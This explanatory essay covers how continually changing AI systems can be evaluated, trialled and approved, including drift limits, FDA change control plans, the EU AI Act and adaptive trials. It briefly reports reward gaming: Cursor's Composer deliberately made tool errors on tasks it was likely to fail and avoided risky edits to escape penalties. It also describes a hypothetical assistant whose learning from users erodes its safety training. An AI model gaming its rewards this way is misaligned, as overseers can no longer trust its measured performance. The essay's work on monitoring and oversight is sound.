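Some loops are too fast to record step by step. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026) study such loops in engineered systems in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*. An analyst can replace a loop with a single node for its settled state if it has exactly one. But the loop may never reach that state. In the earlier example of doctors who respond by degrees, too strong a response can make the predictions alternate forever, and a graph with only the settled state would not show this.

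Desai and colleagues also show that ordinary regression on data from a feedback loop can give an effect the wrong sign. For instance, a thermostat opens the heating valve further on cold days, but the room still stays slightly cooler, so the records could suggest that heating cools the room. Timestamps alone don't prevent this error, because an earlier event isn't necessarily a cause.

Deliberately varying the system is a more reliable way to find the cause. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) proposes adding a little random noise to a live model's predictions. If the noise changes the model's later predictions, the system has feedback, because nothing else could have caused the noise and the later predictions to be correlated. The team can then use this experimental evidence to add an arrow from earlier to later predictions in its causal graph.

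## How can a system that keeps changing be trialled and approved?

A test result describes the system as it was on the day of the test, so anyone who relies on it, such as a hospital or a regulator, needs to know how long it stays valid. The essay *Version Drift* argues that a result loses its value once nobody can show that the current system is equivalent to the tested one, so elapsed time alone doesn't determine when to retest. A result may stay valid for a long time for a tool that extracts data from forms using a pinned model and a fixed prompt. A chat assistant with live search and frequently revised instructions needs new tests far more often. Even a system that never changes may need a new test if its data or users have shifted.

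### Four ways a system can change

| Change | Example | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vendor replaces one release with the next | Return to the earlier release |
| Altered prompt or tool | A chatbot gains web search | Restore the earlier setting |
| Stored memory | An assistant saves a user's preferences | Delete the record |
| Weights that update during use | Users' corrections alter a coding assistant | Restore an earlier copy, and lose everything learned since |

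A product can keep the same name through any of these changes. According to *Version Drift*, Google moves its "latest" labels to each new release, while OpenAI also offers dated snapshots.

The last two rows are forms of continual learning, in which a system keeps adapting after release. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) also count adaptation within a single conversation. Memory leaves the weights fixed but makes behaviour depend on each user's history, so two people using the same model version can get different answers to the same question.

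Memory doesn't always make a system better. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) measured how much systems improve with experience, separately from their initial ability. Leaving earlier material in the model's context worked better than dedicated memory systems. Agents often relied too heavily on what they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned.

### Why evaluations expire

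The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) is about continual learning, in which a model's weights update during use. Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it, so the tested model is the one people use. With continual learning, the model starts to diverge from the tested version as soon as people use it.

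The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate reason, so it learns to refuse less often. After thousands of conversations, the results of the original refusal test no longer describe its behaviour, although nobody has attacked the assistant. The new learning can also overwrite safety training, because both are stored in the same weights.

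The essay suggests four responses, none of them fully developed:

- Drift limits. The model must stay within a measurable distance of the tested one, and exceeding the limit triggers a new evaluation.
- Update logs. Developers record what the model learned in use, so that investigators can trace a change in behaviour.
- Separation. Safety behaviour depends on components that do not learn during deployment.
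- Continuous certification. Regulators monitor the system in use instead of approving it once.

Whether a drift limit catches important changes depends on how drift is measured. Suppose a model must be retested if more than 2% of all its answers change, and one request in 100 is dangerous. If the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests falls from 99% to 50%, only about 0.5% of all answers change, so no retest is required. The limit would have to apply separately to refusals and to every other behaviour that matters.

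A system that learns from its interactions may also learn from frequent testing. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose.

### Are deployed models still frozen?

The essay assumes that today's models learn nothing from conversations with users. This was still broadly true of the leading language models' weights in late 2026. In a commentary of 27 November, Stephen Downes (2026) described such models as normally trained and then frozen. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, one reason to keep them frozen is that malicious users could otherwise teach a model to be racist.

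One exception is Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no significant decline, it releases the new version. Each version stays fixed while people use it, but if an outside evaluator took two weeks to publish a report, the tested version could be 67 releases behind.

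Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make such errors on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring live use and changed the reward. These accounts come from the developer, but they show that a system that passes regular tests still needs monitoring.

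*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) presents a model with 27 billion parameters that edits its own weights and, in one test, repaired a deliberately damaged copy of itself. Evaluators may therefore not be able to assume frozen weights for much longer, and they already cannot assume that an assistant with memory starts every conversation afresh.

### Testing how a system may develop

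Since nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after every small change, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how it changes over time. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories, with ordinary users and with attackers. At intervals, they would pause each copy's learning and measure its abilities and behaviour. They would use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a live system will change, so that developers can intervene early.

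The measurements have to be broad, because training one trait can alter another. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often.

The proposal faces two obstacles, both familiar from physics. Tiny differences between two histories may grow until forecasts fail, as they do in weather prediction. A system may also have several stable states, and developers cannot learn about one state from histories that lead to another. If one user history in 500 leads to a harmful state, there is only an 18% chance that 100 simulated histories will include one that does. Developers could make forecasts easier by limiting how much experience a system accumulates, or by pausing its learning when the forecasts become unreliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how serious the obstacles are.

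### Putting the whole system on trial

Hospitals usually freeze a model's weights before they deploy it. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, argue that this suits language models poorly because developers can keep improving them with new data and users' preferences. Results also depend on the interface, staff training and other models in use, all of which can change while the weights stay fixed.

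Their alternative, dynamic deployment, treats the whole adapting system as the intervention, including the model, its users, the workflow and the procedure for making updates. A hospital might track readmissions, the time doctors spend on each note and expert reviews of the outputs, and respond by retraining the model, rewriting the prompt, changing the interface or teaching staff to use the tool differently. A trial of a frozen model is the special case in which nobody acts on this feedback. A dynamic deployment trial measures the result for patients and does not try to separate the contribution of each part.

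The approach has practical limits. Patient outcomes are hard to collect, and many vendors don't let hospitals change a model's weights. Rosenthal and colleagues also accept that continual learning may be too risky for surgical robots or for systems that act without human supervision. They expect it to help less with predictable tasks, such as diagnosis from images, than with writing notes.

### What adaptive trials borrow from dose-finding

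An adaptive trial changes as results arrive, following rules the researchers set in advance. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a precedent from 1990, the continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher developed for early trials of cancer drugs.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, researchers want the dose at which about 25% of patients have serious side effects, because they believe a stronger dose is more effective but consider a higher rate of side effects unacceptable. They start with two equally likely hypotheses about the drug.

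| Rate of serious side effects | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the drug is mild | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| If the drug is harsh | 10% | 25% | 50% |

1. Average the two hypotheses. The expected rates are 7.5%, 17.5% and 37.5%. The medium dose is closest to 25%, so the first four patients get it.
2. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule. If none of the four has a serious side effect, the probability that the drug is mild rises from 50% to 67%.
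3. Recalculate. The expected rates for the medium and high doses are now 15% and 33%. The high dose is closer to the target, so the next patients get that.

If one of the four had suffered a serious side effect, the expected rates would have been 19% and 40%, and the next patients would have received the medium dose again.

An AI trial can use outcomes for earlier patients to determine what later patients receive, under a rule written before the trial starts. In *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues (2026) say that researchers could retrain a model partway through a trial to remove a bias or add a new type of image. They would need safeguards against overfitting and unintended changes in performance.

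A given drug dose is the same treatment for the fifth patient as for the fiftieth, so evidence about it accumulates, whereas a retrained model is a new treatment that no patient in the trial has yet received. Dose-finding studies also look for a tolerable dose in a small number of patients, and larger trials must then show that the drug works. These studies are therefore a better precedent for adjusting an AI system early in its development than for changing it during the trial meant to prove its benefit. The 2020 reporting guidelines for AI trials left out continuously learning systems as too early in development.

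### The effect of one version or of an updating procedure

Locking a model during a trial makes it clear which treatment the result describes. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes that an algorithm that kept learning could diverge from the version regulators had reviewed, putting its safety and effectiveness in doubt. But the result for a locked model may describe a version that patients will never encounter.

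The two designs estimate different quantities. Suppose a year-long trial randomises the same number of patients each month, and the vendor updates the tool after six months. The table shows hypothetical complication rates for this trial.

| Months | Version | With the tool | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 1 | 18% | 20% | −2 points |
| 7–12 | 2 | 11% | 17% | −6 points |
| Whole year | Updating procedure | 14.5% | 18.5% | −4 points |

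A trial that kept version 1 throughout would have found −2 points if that version's effect had stayed the same. The trial with the update finds −4, which is the effect of the updating procedure in that year, not of either version. A hospital that plans to buy version 2 and keep it needs the version 2 estimate of −6, which is based on only half the patients. That estimate may not apply to the hospital if staff in the trial used version 2 well because they had learned on version 1.

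The control group has to continue throughout the trial. Between the two halves of the year, complications fell by 7 points among patients with the tool, but they also fell by 3 points in the control group. The update therefore accounts for only 4 of the 7 points.

A trial of an updating procedure also needs more than one run of the procedure. If every hospital gets the same updates, even 100,000 patients provide evidence about only one sequence of versions. Suppose the procedure produces a harmful version in one run out of ten. A trial with a single run would miss the danger 90% of the time. If 20 hospitals each retrained the tool separately on their own data, the chance of seeing at least one harmful version would be 88%. But the trial would then estimate the effect of local retraining, which may differ from the effect of a single vendor's updates.

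### How the United States approves planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a middle course between locking a device and letting it learn freely. A manufacturer describes future updates in a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA approves them together with the device. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, according to Healthcare Dive, which reported in December 2024 that all AI devices then on the market were locked. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over these plans in December 2022. The agency issued guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and another version in August 2025.

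The process has five steps, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025) and *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* describe between them:

1. The manufacturer lists the planned modifications, such as retraining on images from new scanners.
2. It writes a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each modification, with criteria that the new version must meet.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications.
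4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.
5. After approval, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, provided that it follows the plan exactly. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, has been through this process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original device. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also checked that the new version was non-inferior to the old one (not worse by more than a set margin) in patient subgroups.

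Both requirements are important. Suppose each update may lower sensitivity by up to 2 points compared with the previous version. Five updates could then lower it from 90% to 80%, even though each one passed. If sensitivity must also stay above the original target of, say, 85%, the manufacturer could not release the third such update, because it would lower sensitivity to 84%.

An update that improves the average result can still make some cases worse. If an old version is right in 900 of 1,000 test cases and a new one in 920, the update may have corrected 60 cases and introduced errors in 40 others. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to self-driving software, counts the cases that got worse and compares each update with the version originally deployed. It also repeats the training with different random settings to separate the effect of the order of updates from chance.

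A test on stored cases holds the environment fixed, however strict its criteria. In the earlier example of retraining on treated patients, the harmful update predicted the stored outcomes perfectly. Such an update could pass under a change plan unless the plan's protocol also required evidence about how doctors would act on the new predictions.

### EU rules for systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and hiring tools. Before such a system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

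Under the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't say how detailed this specification must be. The EU's medical device law has no directly equivalent concept, so a manufacturer subject to both laws can't assume that a change acceptable under one is acceptable under the other.

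Article 15(4) of the Act also covers feedback loops. If a high-risk system continues to learn, its developer must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such loops that remain. This wording may not cover every harmful loop. In the example of retraining on treated patients, the first version's predictions weren't biased in the ordinary sense. It is also debatable whether a model that its developer freezes and retrains every year counts as a system that continues to learn.

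Companies don't yet have to comply with the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

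### How manufacturers have used change plans

Few AI devices in the United States have a change plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. They consider this a missed opportunity to improve devices. Manufacturers with different levels of experience had plans approved, so inexperience doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, but the study could not identify the actual one.

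Other counts are hard to reconcile with this one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Those 22 and the 28 from 2024 total 50, already more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. The studies must have counted differently, which may be partly because the FDA's records are inconsistent. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the reviewers had to resolve discrepancies between the agency's database and its summary of the device.

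These figures count approved plans, not the updates manufacturers have made under them, so they don't show whether the plans have led to better devices or whether any update has caused harm.

The public also learns little about what is in a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that, in the study by Dabek and colleagues, 90% of the public summaries listed the planned modifications, 83% described the protocol, 74% explained how users would be told and 72% mentioned an assessment of the impact. In the radiology review, summaries scored an average of 5 on an eight-point scale, and some scored zero.

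No summary in the radiology review described continuous monitoring of performance or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but hospitals can't check. The review recommends that the FDA make standard public reporting of these controls a condition of approving a plan. Without a trigger for retraining, a plan sets out how the manufacturer may change the device but not when it must act on a change in patients or in doctors' behaviour.
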